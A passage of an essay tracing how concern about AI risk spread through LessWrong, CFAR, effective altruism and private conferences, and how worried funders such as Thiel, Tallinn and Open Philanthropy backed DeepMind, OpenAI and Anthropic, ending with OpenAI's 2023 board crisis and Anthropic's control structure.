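CFAR replied that it would continue its general workshops because it valued an independent community and needed the income. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) records a comment in which Salamon tried to state the workshops' purpose as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and asked for help saying it more clearly. The phrase makes sense, because a course can only help the cause if its teachers really do care about reasoning. If people can tell that a course exists to lead them to a conclusion, they have a reason to distrust what it teaches.

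### Charity, careers and a popular blog

Effective altruism reached a different set of people, who wanted to know how to do the most good with their money or their working lives. Some had read the philosopher Peter Singer on the duty to help the poor. Others had looked up careers with a social purpose and found 80,000 Hours, a non-profit named after the length of a typical career. They learned to compare causes by how many people were affected and how few were already working on them. Such a comparison cannot show that the danger from AI is real, but if one accepts that it is, AI risk ranks very high, because it could affect everybody and for years almost nobody worked on it.

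80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of this growth to active recruiting and training. 80,000 Hours does this work itself, so it has a stake in that explanation. AI also improved greatly over the same years, which may account for some of the growth.

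Tim Urban, who had no such programme, wrote Wait But Why, a blog that explained all sorts of subjects at length with stick-figure drawings. Many readers knew it for his posts on procrastination. In January 2015 he published two long essays on AI that drew on Bostrom and on Kurzweil, the optimistic futurist. The second, *Our Immortality or Extinction*, gave those readers the warning about AI along with the prospect of eternal life. The essays explained much more of the argument than a tweet from Musk could, though they relied on Kurzweil more than Yudkowsky would have wanted.

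### How the ideas reached the AI companies

Before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, Greg Brockman had a LessWrong reading group at the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer. Stripe's engineers had no particular reason to care about AI, which would have made a direct appeal from Yudkowsky harder, but essays on how to think were natural reading for a group of programmers. The essays may have helped persuade Brockman that AI mattered, but he, like Altman, went on to build it.

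By 2023 Peter Thiel, an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, thought Yudkowsky's influence had gone too far. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, Thiel warned Altman at a dinner in November that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's staff. The company's board dismissed Altman a few days later.

Thiel was complaining to a friend, and "half" was a loose figure. His description does not fit very well with what happened next, when more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman came back. An employee could fear superintelligence and still sign out of loyalty, concern for the value of their shares, or a belief that the company would be safer with Altman. But if the essays had reached half the staff, few of those readers were willing to side with the board.

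### What people say brought them into the field

Asking people directly gives better evidence. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work intended to improve the long-term future, including work on AI safety. It asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports how much credit went to different influences, in two sets of figures. One covers 34 organisations, writings and groups that the survey listed. The other comes from a question about each person's few largest influences and includes conversations with particular people.

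| Source of influence | Share of credit among the 34 listed items | Share when conversations are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Particular people | not included | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion sites | 10–20% | about 10% |

The writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer were among the most influential items across several measures, as were 80,000 Hours and university groups. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong did as well or better on some measures but worse on others. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of the credit given to groups. Respondents first came across the ideas at about age 20 on average, roughly when people choose careers.

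When describing that first encounter, 79 of the 217 mentioned a friend, relative or other personal contact. Reading and personal contact often worked together, as when a friend recommended the novel and the reader then spent months on LessWrong. Urban's blog accounted for a surprising number of first encounters, half as many as Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

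These figures do not measure how often the route works. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisers already thought promising, and Rose says the survey mainly captured success stories. Someone who read the Sequences and concluded that Yudkowsky was a crank would not have been invited. Rose found that even the people surveyed gave negative answers about items associated with the rationalists more often than about other items, which suggests that those items put off a fair number of people who never appeared in the data. Open Philanthropy also had an interest in the answers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* says that the 2020 survey and a similar one in 2023 were partly meant to evaluate Open Philanthropy's own grants.

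People who enjoy reading hundreds of essays about probability might have found the AI risk argument convincing anyway. In that case, the essays did more to bring these people together than to change their minds. That would still be useful to a small field, but it would not show that the same essays could persuade an average engineer.

Most AI researchers seem to have missed this route. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 of them, and *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. LessWrong has also become less important as a way into effective altruism. In the movement's regular surveys, the share of members who first heard of it through LessWrong fell from 39 per cent in 2014 to under 10 per cent in 2024, while the share who first heard of it through 80,000 Hours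 rose from at most 5 per cent to almost 16 per cent.

### Recruitment under another name, and a closed culture

One obvious complaint is that people signed up for one thing and received another. The usual defence is that nobody hid the aim. Yudkowsky explained in public why he was teaching rationality, Salamon announced CFAR's priorities on a public website, and Habryka published several pages of reasons for giving away a novel. This defence answers a charge of secrecy well, but it is weaker in the case of a teenager who won a book at an olympiad and had no reason to look up the grant, or of the participant who had chosen CFAR because it seemed separate from MIRI.

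Defenders also say that the essays' purpose was to teach habits of reasoning, and that a reader who used those habits to reject the AI risk argument would still have learned them. One supporter of the olympiad grant wrote that it would be fine if the prizewinners found major flaws in effective altruism. I. J. Good's argument is no less sound when someone learns of it through Harry Potter fan fiction. But Samin wanted his readers to work on AI, so he was plainly hoping they would accept the AI risk argument.

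Another objection is that people who arrive by this route may not think independently afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions bind the field into a single community, in which recruiting and research reinforce each other. If its members learned to reason from the same essays, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, just as three endorsements resting on one source count as one. Lauren Lee, who had taught at CFAR for two years, saw a worse problem, which was that people still depended on trusting a speaker. She wrote in her application to the Long-Term Future Fund that most people's decisions in the San Francisco area's AI risk community seemed "model-free", because they relied on others to tell them what to do and why.

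Outsiders have gone further and called the rationalists a cult. The journalist who had written a book about them disagreed in UnHerd (2020). He described the community as a rare place on the internet where people could argue calmly and in good faith, and he credited Yudkowsky with encouraging this. People in or near the community also dissent openly. Davis names several who reject predictions that AGI is close, including one who wrote an essay calling such predictions a scam. Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, made a criticism that is serious by the standard the Sequences teach. He told Metz in 2025 that Kurzweil's forecasts had come true far more impressively than Yudkowsky's, although Yudkowsky was now the bigger name.

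## Private meetings between the worried, the builders and the investors

People could take up the AI risk argument just by reading Yudkowsky's essays or Bostrom's book. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI also encountered it at dinners, parties and conferences, where they found investors and colleagues. Few records of these conversations exist, so most accounts depend on what participants told journalists years later, when the companies were famous and the participants had reason to care how the story was told.

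### How DeepMind found its first investor

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman starts the story in 2000, when Yudkowsky gave a talk that impressed Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. It is hard to tell how much difference the talk made. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a Kurzweil book he read in 2001 had convinced him computers would become powerful enough for AGI, so he might well have gone into the field anyway. But he did come to share Yudkowsky's worry. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ a close second. Asked about extinction, he said the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

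Legg also had ties to Yudkowsky's circle. He completed a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In London he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who had turned to neuroscience. They decided to build AGI with a third founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

Yudkowsky had meanwhile found a rich supporter. According to Hagey, he met Peter Thiel at a dinner in 2005. Nobody disputes that Thiel's funding followed. Both the New Statesman (2025) and the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a transcript of a 2024 podcast, describe Thiel as an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute. According to LittleSis, an online database of connections between powerful people, he also funded the institute's Singularity Summits.

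The institute held the first Summit at Stanford in 2006. Vassar later told the reporter Cade Metz, in a conversation that Davis published, that he and the others in this circle had wanted to show people that some "fairly simple, short, intuitive logical arguments" about AI deserved attention, and to find out whether anyone could make them rigorous. The Summit also gave people a reason to be in the same city. Davis did not attend the 2008 Summit in San Jose, but he met Vassar at a gathering of blog readers afterwards. Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Summit's name in 2012, and Davis says little came of it after that.

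In 2010 Legg and Hassabis went to the Summit in San Francisco to look for money. Hassabis had reason not to look in London, where he had sought funding for an earlier company. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who wrote a book about Hassabis, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that a man there who called himself a venture capitalist plied Hassabis with drink over lunch, then offered him a job as a currency trader.

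Accounts differ on how Hassabis reached Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them, and that Hassabis walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco house, saw a chessboard and knew he was in luck. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a blogger's summary of Mallaby's book, adds that Legg had first introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit. Mallaby's own account, given in a talk, leaves out Yudkowsky. In that version, Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit, interested him in a point about chess, and was invited to pitch at the house the next day.

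These accounts mostly agree, though the chess conversation cannot have begun the acquaintance in both places. Metz's 2025 New York Times article, *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, repeats his earlier account of Yudkowsky's part and adds no new evidence. Metz's team and Mallaby also both interviewed Hassabis, so the introduction is well attested, though it has fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests.

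Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he began by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight and left the company for later. The business plan would have been a poor way to start. In a conversation at Stanford in 2026, Hassabis recalled that the plan was first to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else, and that "people were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026).

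Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind. Mallaby puts the investment at about $2 million for half the company, which would have valued DeepMind at about $4 million. Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million less than four years later. Tallinn's fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. He commented on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* to correct the occasional claim that he was a founding investor alongside Thiel.

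There is little sign that Thiel invested out of concern for safety. According to another review of Mallaby's book, on LessWrong, he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and, oddly for that date, too mainstream. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had no "plan B" in 2010, since nobody else was crazy enough to back a company whose first product was at least a decade away. If that is right, Yudkowsky's introduction mattered far more than most. But biographers tend to favor turning points, and Hassabis was very good at raising money, so he might have found another backer a year or two later.

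### From a lunch at SpaceX to OpenAI

Hassabis met Elon Musk through Thiel's firm, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. They met at one of the firm's conferences about two years after it invested in DeepMind, and Hassabis secured a tour of the SpaceX factory. Over lunch in the cafeteria, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there.

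Metz and colleagues write that Musk fell silent, that he had not thought of that danger, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Mallaby also describes the silence, and has Musk end it by saying he thinks he wants to do AI too. That line is probably Mallaby's paraphrase, since he was telling the story to amuse an audience and only Musk and Hassabis could have confirmed the words. But Musk did later try to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis pointed out that Musk did not have enough computers.

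Hassabis was raising money to build AGI when he warned Musk about it. He gave only a small part of the AI risk argument and did not explain why a machine would want to follow people to Mars. But he was objecting, in person, to the plan Musk cared about most. The lunch helps explain why Musk was already worried when he recommended Bostrom's book in 2014.

It is harder to trace who interested Altman in AI. He was already interested by February 2014, a year before he praised Bostrom's book. That month, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind, he published a blog post called "AI". He wrote that AI, like any new technology, probably would not work, but that most people were far too pessimistic about its chances.

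Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was in a good position to know about OpenAI, but he knew about DeepMind only by hearsay. He was also teasing a critic, since he went on to suggest that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for having done more than anyone to accelerate AGI.

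Metz and colleagues begin their account of OpenAI with an argument between Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that people would merge with machines and that the best of many kinds of intelligence would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk dined with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley, and they founded OpenAI before the end of the year.

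However, Altman had raised the idea before the party. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public through their later lawsuit, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Mallaby also says that Musk got the idea from Altman. An email from the time is better evidence than memories collected eight years later, and it suggests that the quarrel strengthened Musk's support for a plan he and Altman were already discussing.

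Thiel was among those who pledged money when OpenAI was announced in December, so he had helped finance both companies. But there is little evidence that he, Musk and Altman were all acting on Yudkowsky's argument. Thiel saw an investment that he thought others were wrong to avoid, while Altman worried about who would control AI and concluded that he should build it.

### Four days in Puerto Rico

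Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and three others in 2014. In the podcast episode *EP 7: The Scouts*, he describes the discussion of AI at that time as "completely dysfunctional". People outside the research community, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, were raising concerns, while those inside it either gave the matter no thought or feared that complaints about AI would hurt their funding. The two groups rarely talked, so each thought the other crazy, reckless or unscrupulous. Tegmark decided that AI researchers had to join the conversation.

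The profession's 2008–09 panel supports his claim about the lack of contact, since all its members were AI researchers. Tegmark's institute brought both groups to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, including Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the earlier panel. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Vassar and Vernor Vinge also came, as did Musk, all three founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google.

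The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat anyone's remarks without permission. Otherwise, a professor who admitted to being worried could easily have appeared in a newspaper beside a picture of the Terminator, and a company researcher might have had to explain himself to his employer. With those risks gone, people could try out an idea and take it back. The rules also mean that outsiders cannot check what changed people's minds. Most of what the public knows about the discussions comes from the organisers and from participants who thought they had gone well.

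After the conference the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It opens with the progress of AI and its possible benefits, including the end of disease and poverty, and then recommends research on "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The intelligence explosion appears only in the accompanying list of research topics, after subjects such as employment, the law on driverless cars, and computer security.

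More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Hassabis, Musk and Stephen Hawking. Yann LeCun also signed, since a researcher who dismissed the risk of extinction could still want AI systems to do what people want. The letter drew much wider agreement than earlier appeals, but on a weaker claim. Its wording did make safety sound like a normal research topic, which was largely what the organisers wanted.

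Days later Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy led by Bostrom. Three projects, including one at Berkeley and one at Oxford, studied how a system could learn what people prefer by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received money to work on making AI systems explain their decisions, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values, and Heather Roff on keeping people in control of autonomous weapons.

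Academics at well-known universities now had grants for AI safety work, and a lack of grants had been one of the things holding them back. The average award, about $190,000, could pay for a doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher for a few years. It was unlikely to change the direction of a whole laboratory, and some of the winners would have done similar work under another name. But when a supervisor asked whether AI safety was serious, a young researcher could now point to a funder, a list of respectable colleagues and a published agenda.

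### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safeguards for genetic engineering. Participants discussed and voted on a list of principles, and the organisers kept only the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever, who was by then at OpenAI, signed the principles.

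The principles go much further than the 2015 letter. One is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. Others are that systems that improve themselves should be under strict controls, and that developers should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. Two years after agreeing on "potential pitfalls", many of the same people were willing to endorse a statement that recognized the possibility of extinction. The conferences only partly explain this change, because in between DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players, which most researchers had expected to take another ten years.

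The fifth principle, on avoiding a race, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." On this view, a race is dangerous because a company that spends six months testing a system may lose customers and staff to one that does not, even if both would rather test. If every company can rely on the others to test, none loses by doing so. But the principle does not define the safety standards, identify who would check them, or specify consequences for breaking them, so a company that doubted its rivals would keep their word had as much reason to hurry after signing as before.

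The weakness became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that when he visited Hassabis soon afterwards, Hassabis said "this is war" and that OpenAI had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". His remarks show that a founder who had endorsed cooperation felt he was in a fight. Google hurried out a competing chatbot, Bard, within a few months. The *Book Review* blogger found it unreliable and annoying, but this does not prove that Google broke the principle, because an unreliable chatbot isn't necessarily unsafe.

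In March 2023, Tegmark's institute called for a pause in a letter that repeated another of the Asilomar principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening," the letter said. Six years after organising the Asilomar meeting, the institute was asking governments to step in if the companies would not stop by themselves.

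### What people can do in a room

Musk could have read about superintelligence at any time, but he might have stopped before reaching the part that concerned Mars. In conversation, Hassabis could hear what Musk cared about and respond to it. A listener can also interrupt when a step seems wrong and get a good reply to a good objection. This is one reason to expect a conversation to convey more of an argument than a tweet does.

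A meeting also shows people what the others think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 researchers privately believe the risk deserves study, but each will sign a letter only if at least 20 others are signing. If they read the same article at home, each waits for the rest, nobody signs, and an onlooker concludes that nobody is worried. After four days together, hearing one another admit to some concern, all 60 can sign at once, even if none of them has learned anything new about AI. This is probably much of what happened in San Juan, since Selman and others had known the basic argument for years.

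Conversation can win people over to a weak case just as well as to a strong one. Mallaby says Hassabis's colleagues at his video-game company called him "the Jedi" because he could look people in the eye and make them believe things. When a demonstration of his game crashed at a major trade fair, he told such a good story that he got the funding anyway. Listeners charmed in this way may be right about superintelligence, but their agreement is poor evidence that they are.

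A speaker at these meetings who makes the danger of AGI vivid also makes building it sound important, because the danger and the opportunity rest on the same premise, that AGI is possible and would transform the world. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from the risks because they understood them. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this, and told the reporters that the goal was to reduce the downsides without pausing development. Mallaby found that founders brought up the atomic bomb before he could. Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood near the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

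The same mixture exists at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that the company behind LessWrong bought for $16.5 million in about 2022. The New York Times describes it as the de facto headquarters of the rationalists, whose events have become essential networking for people who want to develop AI. It hosts MATS, a summer programme that trains newcomers in AI safety research. Researchers from companies such as Anthropic often choose the participants, and the programme can lead to a job at one of these companies. Sonia Joseph, a researcher at McGill University and Meta who spent a summer there, said it was a more important way into AI safety than academia. She also said the place felt "mythic", and that even scientists outside the movement found it compelling in the way the Manhattan Project had been.

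### A fundraising venue, and a respectable field

Critics object that the Singularity Summit, which a charity ran to warn people about AI, served as a fundraising venue for a company that set out to build it. They are right. Hassabis and Legg came to raise money, the man who had done most to develop the warning introduced them to an investor, and the investor funded them. This could happen without the organisers intending it, since anyone who gathers the few rich people interested in AGI and the few scientists who want to build it should expect some of them to do business.

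One defence of the introduction is that Legg was among the most worried scientists in the field, and that someone less careful might otherwise have built AGI first. When Legg and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google, they insisted on an independent board to oversee their AGI work. But Legg himself had said in 2011 that, although awareness of the risk was too low, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race once mainstream researchers began to worry. Four years later, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind.

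AI safety research became more respectable in 2015, and people who think the meetings did good usually credit that year's conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The conference's role is uncertain, because AI was improving quickly and Bostrom's book had come out six months earlier. Any good the conference did also would not undo the effects of the 2010 introduction in San Francisco. Whether that introduction sped up AI depends on what Hassabis would have done without it.

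Musk contributed to both kinds of result in 2015. In July his money paid for most of the 37 safety projects, at a cost of about $7 million. In December he and Altman launched OpenAI with pledges of $1 billion, less than a fifth of which donors eventually paid. They hired Sutskever, who had also been in San Juan, to lead its research.

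## Investing in AI companies in order to influence them

Like Musk, others who feared superintelligence helped to fund its development. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, became one of Anthropic's first shareholders. They all hoped the companies would be safer with them as backers than with somebody else.

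Tallinn described his strategy to Semafor in 2023: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." This means investing in a company so that one's own money replaces money from people who are indifferent to safety. Gaining influence over the company is a separate aim, whether through a vote, a board seat or just access to the chief executive. Someone who buys non-voting shares may keep a careless owner out but has no vote. A donor to a non-profit may get a board seat even though the organization has no shares.

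### Who would have paid otherwise

Suppose a worried investor puts $40 million into an AI company, and other people would have supplied $30 million of it. The company has $10 million more than it would otherwise have had, and the worried investor holds a $30 million stake that careless investors would have held. If AI is already moving too fast, the extra $10 million does harm by paying for more chips and researchers. Any benefit has to come from who holds the $30 million stake, or from the investor's influence over the company.

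Leaving aside any say the investor gains in the company, if others would have supplied three quarters of the money, the investment is worthwhile only if each dollar that replaces another investor's does at least a third as much good as each extra dollar does harm. In general, if others would have supplied a fraction *d* of the money, the good per replacement dollar must be at least (1 − *d*)/*d* times the harm per extra dollar.

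| Share others would have supplied | Extra money for the company | Money that changes hands | Good needed per displaced dollar, relative to harm per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4 million | $36 million | one ninth |
| 75% | $10 million | $30 million | one third |
| 50% | $20 million | $20 million | equal |
| 25% | $30 million | $10 million | three times |

This understates how much the investment can add to AI funding, because the displaced money can go to other AI companies. If the careless investors put half of their $30 million into a rival AI company, the industry has $25 million more than it would have had without the investment. A respected investor may also attract others who would have stayed out of AI.

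Estimating *d* is hard, even with good accounts. For example, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) describes Google's purchase of about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. Google had already offered Anthropic $20 billion of further financing on certain conditions, and the purchase reduced that offer to $10 billion. Anthropic got the cash sooner and without the conditions, but it was not $10 billion better off.

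Careful owners can do some good without a vote, because they may press less hard for quick profits and can spend their own profits on safety research. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not gain personally, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

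Investors who want to influence an AI company without speeding it up face a trade-off. If the company has plenty of offers, one careful investor's money will hardly make it grow faster, but the company also has little reason to listen to that investor. A company that badly needs the money will listen, but the money will also speed it up.

### DeepMind's promised oversight board

Tallinn's fund owned only about 1 per cent of DeepMind. Semafor describes him as a board member, so he had more influence than the stake suggests, but he could not have decided a shareholder vote. Musk, another shareholder worried about AI risk, tried to buy the company and failed, and Google bought it in 2014.

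As conditions of selling the company to Google, DeepMind's founders asked Google not to use their technology for military purposes and to let an independent board oversee any AGI they built. The board reportedly met once, at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk took part, and by the end of the year he had co-founded a competitor. DeepMind's leaders kept asking for a more independent legal structure until 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

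Google owned all the shares and paid the bills, so the founders' main threat was to resign. They could have made a stronger demand before the sale, when other buyers were interested, but any promise from Google would have been hard to enforce once it owned the company.

Tallinn told Stephen Hsu, host of the Manifold podcast, that Hassabis had once had another plan, which was for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make its systems safe. Tallinn said the plan stopped working when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI came along. People who said they feared AI had founded or financed all three companies.

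### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2011 Tallinn argued with Holden Karnofsky about Yudkowsky's institute but did not convince him. In May 2012 Karnofsky published an essay on LessWrong explaining why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, would not recommend the institute to donors. He expanded on the Google Maps objection he had put to Tallinn. He also thought that giving a superintelligence a supposedly "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had checked the goal, since they might have made a mistake. It also seemed to him that the institute's forecast depended on too many separate things being true.

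By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of the risk. He wrote that he had once assumed experts had good reasons not to worry about it, but had come to think few had studied it closely. He had also got to know AI researchers who took it seriously. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with him.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. That was reasonable at the time, because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. But OpenAI later put its total donations at about $135 million, which makes the grant equal to 22 per cent of the total. The grant probably sped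 up OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy had intended.

Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. During those years OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who had come to AI partly out of concern for safety, led much of the work on GPT-3. Karnofsky was one of several directors and could not have stopped any of this alone. The board's discussions are not public, so it is hard to say whether he changed anything. In 2021 his wife Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario and several colleagues founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

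By OpenAI's account, Musk gave it less than $45 million. In early 2018, after the other leaders refused to let him take control, he left the board and stopped paying what he had promised. This did not stop the company, because the following year it turned to Microsoft, which had a more commercial interest and was willing to replace his money. That supports the case for displacement, since it suggests that careless investors were ready to fund the company. It also shows how little influence a donor has by threatening to leave.

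### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors later had about as much formal power as a board can have, because they ran the non-profit that controlled the company and no investor had a seat. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had none. On 17 November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, four of the six directors, dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley also had ties to effective altruism.

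Nobody had the legal right to overrule the directors. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of the staff threatened to go. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have controlled an almost empty company while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft. Within five days, they agreed to Altman's return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

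The directors never said that they were stopping a dangerous system, although people often cite these events as proof that a board cannot put safety ahead of profit. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, among other things. If so, the loss of trust was hard to separate from safety, because directors need accurate information to oversee safety procedures.

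The directors also made mistakes. They gave the staff almost no explanation and seem to have had no plan for keeping Microsoft on their side. A better-prepared board might have won. In a 2024 article for the Economist, Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with making a profit.

### Tallinn and the founding of Anthropic

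Anthropic was a more promising case for investors worried about AI risk, because its founders shared the worry. Tallinn led its first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He told Semafor that he got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn, among others. The accounts could both be true if they describe different conversations. For judging whether Tallinn's money displaced other investment, it matters more that Amodei reportedly approached other people, which suggests that Anthropic had alternatives. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested in that round, so Anthropic could attract conventional investors. But it is unclear how much of the $124 million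 it would have raised without Tallinn.

Tallinn was glad at the time to have a company that focused on safety, but he had doubts about adding a competitor, which he told Semafor was also "proliferation". He chose not to sit on the board and instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that taking a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024, which gave Tallinn a voice there through someone he trusted.

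The next big investment came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022 in exchange for non-voting shares. It collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024 FTX's administrators, who had to repay its customers, sold the stake, about 8 per cent of Anthropic, for around $1.3 billion. An Abu Dhabi fund was the largest buyer. The administrators' job was to get a good price, whether or not the buyers worried about AI. Even when an investor who worries about AI takes the place of one who doesn't, the effect lasts only until that investor sells the shares.

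### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than rely on shareholders to share their worries. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect most of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Zinner adds that the trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the general vote fills the other three.

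| Holder | Claim on profits from these shares | General votes | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects four of seven |
| Founders, through their joint share | None | 50.1% | Can elect the other three |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | Yes | 49.9% | Cannot elect any without the founders |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None | None |

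According to Zinner's figures, Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google owns 13.4 per cent. Neither can vote its shares on general matters, so neither could use them to dismiss a chief executive who delayed a profitable product. The founders also could not fill the whole board with friends.

The trust is a weaker check than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management and works mainly by choosing directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, so its appointees held four of the seven seats. One of the four resigned the next month, and by early October the trust had not filled the vacancy (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and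 the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

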